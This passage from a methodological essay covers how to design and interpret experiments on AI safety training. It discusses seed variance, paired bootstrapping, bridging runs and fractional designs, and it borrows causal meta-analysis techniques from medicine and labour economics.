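When money is short, researchers cut repeat runs with different seeds first. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) explains what is lost without them. The team had been comparing recipes by their scores until they realised that every comparison assumed a second run of the same recipe would score the same. They then changed only the seed and got what they call "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all". Training contributed roughly twice as much variance as the sampling error that papers usually report.

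If researchers test each trained model once, ε mixes the luck of the training with the luck of the test. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that learn to move around small grid maps, separates these by testing the same weights repeatedly on the same maps. With attack prompts in place of maps, the same approach gives the variance of an average score for one version on one base model:

σ²(seed)/nₛ + σ²(prompt)/nₚ + σ²(seed × prompt)/(nₛnₚ) + σ²(noise)/(nₛnₚnᵣ),

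for nₛ seeds, nₚ prompts and nᵣ answers to each prompt. More prompts and more answers shrink every term except the first, so ten thousand prompts can't replace a second training run. The prompt term largely cancels when two versions face the same prompts, which is a good reason to use the same ones.

The model above also assumes that seed noise is equally large in every cell, but it may differ between cells. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on data with either 1.21% unsafe images or none, using five training seeds and five generation seeds for each condition. With 1.21% unsafe images, the rate of unsafe output had a standard deviation of 0.65 points, and the training seed accounted for 6% of the variance. With no unsafe images, the standard deviation was 2.68 points, and the training seed accounted for 55% of the variance. Pooling the two conditions would overestimate the noise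 in the first and underestimate it in the second.

Some recipes produce two clusters of outcomes with little in between. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), the second cluster became visible only with the tenth seed. Five seeds or fewer were enough to show that a repair beat the base model, but telling apart two noisy cells with averages 0.18 apart and a standard deviation of about 0.3 would have taken about 46 seeds each. The seed of the final training step explained at most 10% of the variance there. Most of the variance came from fresh draws of the training data and leftover variation between runs, so a repeat of any recipe in which a model helps write its training data should start by generating the data again.

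Running more seeds can't make up for having too few base models. Even if researchers knew the exact effect on each of four base models, and those effects had a standard deviation of 6 points, the 95% interval for the standard deviation in the wider population would run from 3.4 to 22 points, assuming effects there are normally distributed. The base model might hardly matter, or it might matter more than anything else. With 25 models and the same 6 points, the interval would be 4.7 to 8.3. Both calculations also assume that the models are independent draws from the population, which is a poor assumption for two Llamas and two Qwens.

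Chang and colleagues ranked two pretraining corpora by how often one safety-trained model from each failed to refuse. In 23.4% of cases, this ranking differed from the one based on the averages of all six models per corpus. Using three base models instead of one would cut the standard error from 3.44 to 1.99 points. A developer who cares only about four particular models can test those four and ignore the wider population.

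### Twenty-five BERTs and a paired bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues published their 25 BERT models in 2021 and tested an intervention on them. The models are now mostly of historical interest, but the test design is still a good pattern for safety training.

The intervention aimed to reduce gender bias by swapping gendered pronouns in the pretraining text. The researchers measured bias with a BERT-based system that works out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations. The score is the correlation between the system's gender preference for each occupation and official employment figures, so a lower score means less bias. In one version of the intervention, the researchers continued pretraining each of the 25 models for 50,000 steps on the altered text. In the other, they trained 25 new models from scratch on altered text for two million steps.

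Before any intervention, the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. Little of this variation was noise from training the pronoun system, which the researchers did five times on each BERT model. The averages for the 25 models had a standard deviation of 0.11, while averages for random groups of five runs would have had a standard deviation of 0.05. The researchers also trained 25 pronoun systems on each of two models, and the correlation averaged 0.368 for seed 0 and 0.571 for seed 1.

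Continued pretraining on the altered text lowered the average from 0.423 to 0.261, a difference of −0.162. That is a large improvement, but it is smaller than the gap between seeds 0 and 1. Someone who compared an untreated model from seed 0 with a treated model from seed 1 could easily have concluded that the intervention increased bias. Comparing each model with its own untreated copy avoids this, and the paired bootstrap turns those comparisons into a statement about uncertainty:

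1. Draw 25 pretraining seeds at random from the 25, with replacement. Some seeds will appear two or three times and others not at all.
2. Draw 60 occupations from the 60 in the same way.
3. Compute the average bias of the untreated models for these seeds and occupations, counting repeats as often as they appear. If a model has several pronoun systems, average over them first.
4. Do the same for the treated models, with exactly the same seeds and occupations, and subtract.
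5. Repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.

The spread of the 1,000 differences shows how much the estimate might have changed with other seeds and occupations. The p-value, which is the share of draws in which the intervention failed to reduce bias, was 0.001.

Using the same seeds for the untreated and treated models matters a lot. Suppose three models have bias of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 before treatment and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 after it. Each model improved by 0.1 or 0.2, so a paired draw always gives an average change between −0.2 and −0.1. Separate draws might compare untreated models at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 with treated ones at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, and the intervention would appear to increase bias by 0.1.

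The models trained from scratch had no untreated copies, so Sellam and colleagues had to draw seeds separately for each group. Training from scratch lowered the bias correlation by a further 0.064, which was not significant (p = 0.132). If they had resampled only the seeds and kept the 60 occupations fixed, they would have got p = 0.005 and could have concluded that training from scratch, which takes more compute, was better. Resampling only the occupations would have given p = 0.053.

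The seeds-only figure shows whether the result would hold for new models, but only on these same 60 occupations. Similarly, resampling only the seeds can support a safety study's claim about one benchmark, but a claim about harmful requests in general requires resampling the prompts too.

To apply the method to safety training, researchers can replace pretraining seeds with base models and occupations with attack prompts. The proof behind the method covers harmful-response rates because they are averages over test items. Sellam and colleagues only conjecture that the result extends to other kinds of scores. Prompts that share a jailbreak template are not independent, so it is safer to resample whole templates than individual prompts. The method also needs more than a few base models. With four, a bootstrap can draw only 35 different sets, and it understates the spread between models by about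 13%.

The experiment doesn't show which BERT models responded most to the intervention. Each model had only one run of continued pretraining, so a larger improvement in one model could be due to effect modification or to chance variation in that run. The five pronoun systems per model can't separate these explanations, because all five were built on the same run. A second run per model would have been enough to begin separating them, and each run took only a fortieth as many steps as training from scratch.

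### A bridging run

Few laboratories will pay for a full table. Cheaper designs leave some cells empty, and each one leaves its own questions open.

| Design | Identifies | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging run (old recipe on the new model) | Whether the models differ under the old recipe, and whether the recipes differ on the new model | What the new recipe does to the old model |
| Swapping one recipe part at a time | Which part matters on this model, given the other parts | Parts that matter only together, and other models |
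| Fixed-recipe arm beside a retuned arm | How much of a weak result comes from unsuitable settings | Whether the fixed settings favoured the old model |
| Fraction of the crossed table | Average effects and some interactions | Effects that the chosen cells leave aliased |

The second invented laboratory, which got −5 by training N with L, could make a bridging run by training N with K. If the result were near −30, L would be a weaker recipe than K for N. If it were near −5, N would be less responsive to K than M was. A result around −18 would mean that both changes contributed, at least when the model is changed before the recipe.

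The laboratory should also repeat K on M, where the result is already known. A copy of K may differ from the original in some unrecorded way, such as a library version or a default setting. If the copy gives −30 on M, a weak result on N is informative. If it gives −12 on M, the laboratory has found a hidden version of K and should identify the difference before interpreting the result on N.

With seed noise of 9.1 points, a bridging experiment needs about four seeds per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point gap at the usual 5% level. For the same chance of detecting a 10-point gap, it needs about fourteen seeds per cell.

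### Changing one part of a recipe

Once a laboratory knows that two recipes produce different results on the same model, it can look for the part responsible by changing one part of K at a time, first the data, then the reward model, then the algorithm. For five parts, this takes six recipes (K and five altered copies), while testing every combination would take 32.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers made models less safe, and tested whether the new material or the process of updating the weights caused the decline. The researchers kept the questions from two instruction data sets and had Llama-3.2-1B write new answers to them. They then trained the same model on either its own answers or the original ones, with five seeds for each.

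Training the model on its own answers left it much less harmful than training it on the supplied answers. For one data set, training on its own answers made the model slightly safer after one pass, but after further passes it was slightly more harmful than before training. Most of the damage therefore came from the supplied answers. The five seeds matter because, in the same study, changing only the seed could move a Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82.

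The answers supplied in the swap may differ from the model's own in content, length, tone and layout, and any of these differences could cause the effect. The researchers therefore attribute it to content, format or both. They also ran the experiment on only one base model, and another model would have written different answers.

Changing exactly one thing is also harder than it sounds. The same study points out that if two data sets differ in size, training runs can match in the number of passes over the data or the number of steps, but not both. Researchers have to choose which to hold fixed and report their choice.

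Chang and colleagues took the three 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on one corpus and replaced the safety examples in the supervised fine-tuning with an equal number from other public sources, leaving the DPO stage unchanged. Including the original data, this gave two versions of the safety training on three base models, with two seeds each. They studied which jailbreaks work on a model, not the size of τ. With the original data, the pattern of successful jailbreaks was more similar between two safety-trained copies of one base model than between two models from different pretraining runs. The gap was 0.175 on a correlation scale, and 0.178 with the replacement data, so the base model's influence on the pattern of failures persisted after a considerable change of safety data.

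A laboratory can test the effect of settings such as the learning rate by training the new model twice, once with the old settings and once with settings tuned for it. Suppose K cuts harmful responses by 30 points on M, by 12 on N with M's settings, and by 27 on N after retuning. Then 15 points of the apparent 18-point difference between the models came from settings that didn't suit N.

The old settings were already tuned for M, so a fair comparison also requires testing the settings tuned for N on M. The laboratory should choose the settings with one set of seeds and measure the result with another, because the settings that score best during tuning usually owe part of their score to chance.

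### Running a fraction of the table

Swapping parts one at a time can mislead when their effects depend on each other. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to the architecture and optimiser of a small language model. The study measured error in predicting text, so its findings don't bear on safety, but its design would suit safety experiments well. One change, a gate on the model's attention layers, reduced the error by 0.019 when it was the only change. Averaged over combinations with the other four, it increased the error by 0.0018, which is within the noise. A laboratory that tested each change alone would have kept the gate for a benefit that mostly disappears when it is combined with the other changes.

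Five changes make 32 combinations, and Sengupta ran the 16 with an odd number of changes switched on, using two seeds for each. This choice is balanced, because each change is on in half of the runs, and within that half every other change is on half the time. But it also causes aliasing, which means that some effects can't be separated. If "on" is coded as +1 and "off" as −1, the five codes multiply to +1 in every chosen combination, so the code for the gate always equals the product of the other four. The measured effect of the gate therefore includes any four-way interaction among the other changes. Similarly, the measured interaction between two changes includes the three-way interaction of the remaining three. More seeds would make these combined estimates more precise, but separating the effects requires running more of the 32 combinations.

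Sengupta reports that, of the 16 combinations, the one with all five changes had the lowest error with both seeds. Although the gate had no effect on average, it is unclear whether removing it from this combination would raise the error, because nobody ran the other four changes without it.

For safety training, the base model can be one of the five switches, next to the data, the source of feedback, the algorithm and the prompt format. Sixteen combinations with two seeds make 32 runs, fewer than the 36 of the full design above. They would show the average effect of each recipe part and whether it differs between the two base models, as long as three-way interactions are small. (With only two base models, they would of course show nothing about models in general.)

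Running only a fraction of the combinations is riskier with fewer switches. If a laboratory varies the recipe, the model and the test, and runs four of the eight combinations, the effect of the recipe is aliased with the interaction between model and test, so the data cannot separate the two. That interaction could easily be large, for instance if N recognises one of the tests as artificial and M recognises neither.

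With many recipes and many models, if the effects add, the filled cells are enough when you can get from any one of them to any other by moving along rows and columns and stopping only on filled cells. Three recipes and four models need at least 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 well-placed cells, and each further cell helps check whether the effects add. If ten laboratories each test their own recipe on their own model, nine bridging runs would connect the cells, for example if each laboratory except the last sent its recipe to the next. Those nine runs could not also test whether the effects add, so a tenth and an eleventh would be well worth doing.

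### What others need in order to add a cell

These experiments work only if the second laboratory can run the first one's recipe. It needs the filtered training data in the order used. If a model wrote some of that data, the second laboratory also needs the prompts and preferably the stored responses, which can also be used to give two base models an identical signal. It needs the reward model's weights. If a commercial model was the judge, as GPT-4o was for Zhang, the first laboratory should publish the exact version, the grading instructions and the individual verdicts, because the company may withdraw the model. The second laboratory also needs the prompt format, including any system prompt and the markers around each turn.

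Papers should report settings more carefully than they usually do. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) compared GPT-2 models fine-tuned on company emails under the same formal privacy guarantee. Measured privacy varied about twice as much between settings as between seeds, so a paper that reports only seeds leaves out the larger source of variation. Papers should also report the settings that the laboratory tried and rejected, and the rule for choosing among them.

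Finally, other researchers need checkpoints of the exact base model and of the trained model from every seed, so that a sceptic can change the test without repeating the training. Chang and colleagues released their code, the weights of their safety-trained models and a verdict for each prompt, but not the models' answers, so anyone who wants to try a different judge has to generate new ones.

Shared toolkits can supply much of this. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) looked at 24 recent methods for keeping a model safe while a customer fine-tunes it, and found that over 60% had been tested on a combination of data sets that no other method used. Its toolkit gives such methods a common interface. One configuration, written as code, records the model, data, method, settings and tests, so nobody has to rely on memory to rerun an experiment. The toolkit also controls how much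 harmful material goes into the customer's data.

That covers much of the recipe side of the table. In their own demonstration, with 30% harmful data mixed into one instruction set, ordinary fine-tuning gave a harmfulness score of 3.53 out of 5, and a method called Lisa gave 2.01. Since both runs used the same base model and data, the gap comes from the difference in treatment, unless it is chance variation between seeds. But all the fine-tuning runs start from Llama-2-7b-chat, so they fill only one column of the table and can't reveal effect modification by the base model.

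SafeTuneBed's configuration has a field for the base model's name, so adding a second column for another model is technically easy. However, the toolkit also stores default settings for each method and data set, and a user who changes only the model's name will carry over settings chosen for Llama 2. The result works well as a fixed-recipe arm, provided the user knows the settings were carried over. SafeTuneBed can also evaluate models trained elsewhere, but it cannot supply checkpoints that nobody has released.

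### When nobody can afford the table

Running the experiment's 36 training runs is affordable for small models, even if no company would do it with its largest model. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, made about 240 training runs on models of up to 7 billion parameters in about 235 GPU-hours, or roughly an hour per run. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 2025 cost $17.42 or $37.95 per run, depending on the data, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. At those prices, 36 runs would cost between about $630 and $1,370.

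Outsiders who pay for fine-tuning still don't fully control how the model is trained. OpenAI's service did not specify its fine-tuning method, and GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after training on data that had made the open models more harmful. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning, which would mean that every customer gets a hidden version of the treatment.

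Pretraining is the step that requires a prohibitive amount of compute. One BERT model took about 1,728 TPU-hours, and Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 GPU-hours for a single model with 7 billion parameters. But a crossed design for safety training doesn't need new pretraining unless the claim is about what a pretraining procedure tends to produce. Even then, researchers can often use public collections, such as the one that supplied all 75 base models in the jailbreak study.

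Li's results are a good reason not to fill the table with small models and assume that large ones behave the same. He trained Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes with a range of methods and tested them on grade-school mathematics. The table gives the gains in percentage points for the five methods he ran at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. IPO, KTO and SimPO are relatives of DPO.

| Method | Gain at 1.5B (from 31.2%) | Gain at 7B (from 75.8%) |
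|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +23.2 | +0.6 |
| IPO | +21.1 | +5.5 |
| KTO | +20.0 | +4.4 |
| DPO | +17.9 | +8.0 |
| SimPO | +7.5 | +10.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning ranks first of the five methods at 1.5 billion parameters but last on the larger model, so a laboratory that chose its method on the smaller model would have picked the worst one for the larger. SimPO rises from last to first, although its own effect hardly changed. The other four methods lost most of their benefit, perhaps partly because the larger model already solved three-quarters of the problems.

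Li attributes the reversal to scale, which is plausible, but the training method changed too. Training could alter all the weights at 1.5 billion parameters, but only a small set of added weights at 7 billion. He compared both methods at 3 billion parameters, found almost no difference, and concluded that the method doesn't explain the reversal at 7 billion. He didn't have the hardware to test this directly by training all the weights at 7 billion, so his conclusion relies on the reasonable but untested assumption that the 3 billion result also holds at that size.

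Li discovered that a bug in widely used software had made his runs ignore the random seed, so repeats meant to be independent were identical. He fixed the bug and repeated experiments at the two middle sizes, but the repeated results at 7 billion parameters still show a standard deviation of exactly zero, which suggests that they come from before the fix. Anyone who runs several seeds should check that the trained models actually differ. It is also unsafe to assume that a larger model's results vary as much between seeds as a smaller model's. With the bug fixed, DPO's standard deviation was 0.61 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.01 at 3 billion (the latter from only two seeds).

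Small models are still useful for deciding which expensive runs to make. A developer can run the full table at two or three affordable sizes and see how the differences between versions change with size. If version A beats B by about the same amount at each size, one run of each on the large model may be enough of a check. If the lead shrinks or reverses, the small-model results can't settle the matter, and the developer should spend its money on large-model runs for the cells that could change its decision. Often that is a single cell, last year's recipe on this year's model, which requires one extra round of safety training if the developer has kept the old recipe in working order. When that training is a long reinforcement-learning run, even one extra round may be too much. The developer can instead run both recipes for a fraction of the usual length, though the resulting comparison may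 not hold for the full-length versions.

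## Drawing conclusions from many published studies

Someone who can't afford even one extra training run has to work from published results. Medical researchers are often in the same position because they can't rerun old trials. They usually use meta-analysis, which combines the effects from many studies into one estimate.

### What a pooled average estimates

Write yᵢ for the effect that study i reports. The standard random-effects model is

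yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ,

where μ is the mean effect, uᵢ is the amount by which the true effect in study i differs from μ, and eᵢ is the error from using a limited number of seeds and prompts. If study i applied version k to base model m, then μ + uᵢ is τ(k, m). So μ is an average of τ over some population of recipe-model pairs, and the analysis treats the published pairs as a random sample from it.

A base model and a training recipe appear together in the literature because a laboratory had the model, liked the recipe and got a result worth publishing, not because anyone sampled the pair. The average effect pooled across studies therefore depends on which pairs are popular as well as on what the recipes do.

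A confidence interval for μ describes how precisely we know this average. A developer about to train a new model needs the range in which the effect for the next pair will probably fall, which is a prediction interval:

μ̂ ± t√(T² + SE²).

Here μ̂ is the estimated mean, SE its standard error, T the standard deviation of the true effects across studies, and t a multiplier close to 2.

Suppose that sixteen studies report an average change of −15 points in harmful responses. Suppose also that T, the standard deviation of the true effects across pairs of base model and treatment version, is 12 points, and that each study's error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the mean is √((12² + 5²)/16) = 3.25 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −22 to −8, and the method appears to reduce harmful responses on average. The 95% prediction interval for the effect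 in a new pair is wider, from about −42 to +12, and the method would increase harmful responses in about one new pair in eight. With a thousand studies, the confidence interval would shrink to less than a point on either side of the mean, but the prediction interval would still run from about −39 to +9, because adding studies doesn't reduce the variation between pairs.

The prediction interval is reliable only if the next pair resembles the earlier ones, and with four or five studies the estimate of T is very imprecise. The interval also doesn't show whether versions, base models or tests cause the spread.

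### Letting the treatment differ between studies

Sobel, Madigan and Wang (2016), in *Causal Inference for Meta-Analysis and Multi-Level Data Structures*, separate four causes of differences between studies. They consider the outcome that each subject would have under each treatment in each study. For trained models, that means writing Y(k, m, s), with s for the study. The four causes are then:

- *Response inconsistency.* The same recipe on the same model would give another result in another study, for instance because the test differs.
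- *Grouping of nonequivalent treatments.* The studies used versions that act differently, and the analysis counts them as one.
- *Nonignorable assignment.* The choice of treatment depends on how the subject would respond, as when a laboratory gives each model the recipe that suits it.
- *Composition.* The studies contain different subjects, who respond differently. This is effect modification by the base model.

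Sobel and colleagues applied their framework to patient-level data from 29 placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004. Laboratories can observe response inconsistency directly in language models because any number of them can train copies of the same weights, whereas a patient usually takes part in only one trial.

Few meta-analyses make such distinctions. *A survey of methodologies on causal inference methods in meta-analyses* started from 17,280 titles and found three distinct methods. The first assumption in *A causal meta-analysis framework for clinical trials with unequal randomization ratios* rules out hidden versions by including the condition that each treatment has only one version. *A Two-Stage Method for Extending Inferences From a Collection of Trials* instead allows a patient's outcome under the same treatment to differ between studies, since two hospitals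 may get different results for unmeasured reasons.

Once each study has its own treatment version, the next step is to standardize all the studies to the same population of base models. Suppose two studies each train ten base models, some already tuned as assistants and others only pretrained.

| | Tuned models | Pretrained models | Study average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe K | −10 (8 models) | −30 (2 models) | −14 |
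| Recipe L | −5 (2 models) | −25 (8 models) | −21 |

K is better than L by 5 points on both kinds of model, but L looks better by 7 points because its study had more of the models that respond strongly. If w(x) is the share of models of kind x in a chosen target population, the standardised effect of version k is Σₓ w(x) τ(k, x). With equal shares, this gives −20 for K and −15 for L.

Beclin, Courrèges-Vartanian and colleagues (2026) standardise in this way in *Causally Interpretable Meta-Mediation Analysis With Missing At Random Mediator and Outcome Data*. They label each treatment with the study that used it, because trials of one drug may differ in dose or in how patients take it. They study how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In safety training, the mediator could be the number of rewarded refusals during the run. Their estimate takes the link from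 mediator to outcome from one study and the mediator itself from another, then applies both to one target population. Changing only the study that supplies the link shows whether the link differs between studies.

The calculation needs data on each subject's treatment, mediator, outcome and baseline characteristics, and on the characteristics of the target population. It assumes that those characteristics cover everything that affects the outcome and differs between the studies and the target. If K and L still differ after standardisation, the cause could be the recipe or an unrecorded property of the models.

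### Checking the controls first

The assumption about characteristics is partly testable when all the studies use the same control condition, as Vo, Porcher and colleagues (2019) point out in *A novel approach for identifying and addressing case-mix heterogeneity*. Untreated subjects with the same characteristics should then have the same average outcome in every study. If they don't, either the control conditions differed or the list of characteristics is incomplete.

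The check is simpler with a publicly released model, because the original model should score the same in both papers. The two studies of BCT fail this check because Gemma 3 27B scored very differently in them before BCT.

The economists Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer applied the same reasoning to job training in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences* (2005). They wanted to predict the effect of a new programme from programmes already run elsewhere, and compared four from the mid-1980s. Their method, as a World Bank blog post explains, matches people in the old location to similar people in the new one, then reweights the old results using these matches. The control groups had the same treatment everywhere, which was no training. Any difference that remained between matched controls therefore could not come from the training, and pointed to the population or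 the local economy.

Adjusting for earlier earnings and personal characteristics removed many of the differences between controls who had some recent work experience. The trainees were harder to match. In the working-paper version, Hotz and colleagues surmised that the likely cause was differences in the programmes' components, which amount to hidden treatment versions. In the published article, they were less pessimistic and judged that, for many of the locations, the components didn't differ enough to make the predictions inaccurate. To make such predictions credible, they recommended in the working paper that programmes record participants' earlier earnings and characteristics, and the specific services provided.

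Hotz, Imbens and Klerman's *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN*, a later study of California's GAIN programme, called the methods promising for applying results from one place to another, at least for welfare programmes. It also compared two versions of such programmes and found that those which pushed people straight into work did better in the early years than those which taught them skills, but that this advantage later disappeared.

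### Case mix, mediator and remainder

Gilbert, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *A novel decomposition to explain heterogeneity in observational and randomized studies*, divide the gap between two studies' results into parts. In the invented example, L's result minus K's is −21 − (−14) = −7 points. Applying L's effects to the mix of models in K's study gives 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−25) = −9. The case-mix part of the gap is therefore −21 − (−9) = −12 points. The rest is the difference between L and K on the same mix of models, −9 − (−14) = +5 points. The two parts have opposite signs because L's recipe is weaker than K's on that mix, but L's study included more responsive models.

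A mediator can divide the +5 further. Suppose K's average effect would have been −11 instead of −14 if it had produced only as many rewarded refusals as L did. Then the number of rewarded refusals accounts for 3 of the 5 points, and 2 remain. Gilbert and colleagues call this remainder "pure effect modification", meaning that the study itself changes the outcome. The name is confusing here because effect modification by a recorded property of the base model belongs to the case-mix part, while the remainder can contain hidden versions, differences between tests and unrecorded properties of the models. A large remainder therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

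The researchers applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that offered vouchers to families in American public housing so they could move to less poor neighbourhoods. The outcome was whether a boy later had a psychiatric disorder, and the mediator was whether he had ever attended a school that was not high-poverty. Among about 2,100 boys in four cities, case mix accounted for roughly 62% of the variation in effects, the mediator for 5% and the remainder for 33%. The 62% and 33% shares have standard errors of about 11 percentage points, and the researchers simplified the analysis for illustration.

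Randomisation within each study guarantees only some of the assumptions. Among subjects with the same recorded characteristics, which study a subject was in must also be unrelated to the outcome and mediator that the subject would have under each treatment. No unrecorded factor may influence both the mediator and the outcome, and every kind of subject must have had some chance of being in either study. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that the division also depends on the order in which one makes the changes. In the invented example, the order of case mix and recipe doesn't matter, because K beats L by the same 5 points on both kinds of model.

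### Different effects or different mixes of versions

A single study can also contain several versions, and some groups of subjects may get the weak ones more often. Heiler and Knaus (2023), in *Effect or Treatment Heterogeneity?*, show how to distinguish this from a real difference in response. Write p(k | m) for the share of runs on models of kind m that used version k, and p(k) for the share over all runs. The apparent effect for kind m is then

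Σₖ p(k | m) τ(k, m) = Σₖ p(k) τ(k, m) + Σₖ [p(k | m) − p(k)] τ(k, m).

The first sum on the right uses the same mix of versions for every kind of model, so if it differs between kinds, the models themselves respond differently. The second sum is what each kind's own mix contributes.

The earlier versions A and B lower harmful responses by 20 and 4 points on every model. If 80% of runs on large models use A but only 30% of runs on small models do, with equal numbers of runs on each, the apparent effects are −16.8 points for large models and −8.8 for small ones. If both groups instead used A in 55% of runs, the overall share, both effects would be −12.8. The whole 8-point gap comes from the choice of version, although a pooled analysis would suggest that the method works less well on small models.

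Heiler and Knaus found something close to this in Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Access to the programme raised men's earnings more than women's. Men trained more often for skilled trades and women for lower-paid service jobs, and holding the mix of training equal removed 73% of the gap. They also studied smoking in pregnancy, which lowered birth weight by 69 grams more for white mothers than for black mothers. White mothers smoked more heavily, but that explained only 12% of the gap.

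Both results depend on records of which version each person received. Without those records, the method can't separate versions that an analysis has lumped together. The method also assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of version was unrelated to how well each person would have done, and that everyone had some chance of getting each version. Participants in Job Corps chose their training together with counsellors, so the 73% is reliable only if the 55 characteristics that the analysis adjusted for capture whatever influenced both that choice and the outcome.

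### Few studies, related models and secret recipes

The formulas carry over to language models without change, but the data usually don't meet their requirements.

| Method | What the studies must record | Weak point for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Standardising, as in Beclin and colleagues | Properties of each base model, in the studies and in the target population | Some kinds of model never received some recipes |
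| Dividing the gap, as in Gilbert and colleagues | The same properties, and the mediator for every run | Papers seldom publish training logs |
| Separating the mixes, as in Heiler and Knaus | The version used in every run | Laboratories choose the version that suits the model |

Data on AI safety training are very scarce. Heiler and Knaus had 9,708 people in one application and 511,940 births in the other, whereas even the unusually large experiment on consistency training had 108 faulty models, derived from seven originals. If every study of K used tuned models and every study of L used pretrained ones, calculating the standardised effect of K would require K's result on pretrained models, which nobody has measured. Software may still print an estimate, but it will come from the analyst's assumptions about the missing combinations.

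Models that share ancestors also add less information than the same number of unrelated models. Viechtbauer (2024) describes a multilevel model for several estimates from one study, which separates variation between studies, σ₁², from variation within them, σ₂². True effects from the same study then have a correlation of ρ = σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²). One can treat model families the same way. If twelve base models come from three families of four, with a correlation of 0.8 within each family, they give about as precise an estimate of the mean effect as 12/(1 + 3 × 0.8) ≈ 3.5 unrelated models.

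Missing information about training recipes may be the hardest obstacle. König and colleagues note that companies routinely keep even the parameter counts of proprietary models secret, and that documentation for open models often omits the mix of pretraining data. Analysts therefore leave most of the recipe out of their analysis or use a stand-in for the missing part, which may change the question they are answering.

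König and colleagues also explain why comparing public models can mislead even with good records. Newer model families need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but so could training data, which developers have been choosing to look more like the benchmarks. Calendar time affects both architecture and training data, so it confounds the comparison.

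The same problem can arise in safety training. Suppose method X had an effect of −10 points on 2023 models and method Z had an effect of −30 points on 2026 models. If the newer models saw many more refusals in pretraining, X might also have an effect of −30 points on them. Adding the year to a regression can't separate the methods' effects from differences between the models if each method appears in only one year.

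Pooling families can also mislead because conclusions about which training data is best can reverse when other settings change, so an average over families may describe none of them. Estimating the effect separately for each family would avoid this but needs more models per family, and König and colleagues regard the conflict between precision and relevance as fundamental. They add that public data alone cannot show whether confounding is absent. Showing this requires experiments, such as a crossed design, or prior knowledge of how the models came about. Pooled studies of public models are therefore reasonable for finding hypotheses about safety training but poorly suited to distinguishing hidden versions from effect modification.

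### Reading two conflicting papers

A reader with two papers that disagree can do without most of this statistics. Four steps usually go as far as the evidence allows:

1. List the differences between the recipes, including the data, objective, algorithm, settings, prompt format, stopping rule and the rule for choosing the final run. Write "unknown" where a paper omits something. Do the same for the control.
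2. List the differences between the base models, including the exact checkpoint, size, pretraining data, earlier tuning and starting score. Note any common ancestor.
3. Look for shared cells, meaning two recipes on one model or one recipe on two models. Search the appendices and other papers as well. If both papers tested the same untouched model, compare its scores.
4. Write down each paper's claim and cross out whatever no cell supports.

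The comparison of untouched scores in step 3 deserves more attention than it usually gets. *The Role of Method in Treatment Effectiveness Research* (Wilson and Lipsey, 2001) synthesized 319 meta-analyses of psychological, behavioural and educational treatments and found that study methods accounted for nearly as much of the variation in results as treatment features did.

A reader who applies these steps to the two BCT papers will find that both include Gemma 3 27B, but its untrained scores differ between them.

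The results therefore show only that one BCT recipe greatly reduced successful attacks on Gemma 3 27B under one team's test, and that another recipe did not under another team's test. They don't support a general claim that BCT protects this model against jailbreaks, or that it fails to.
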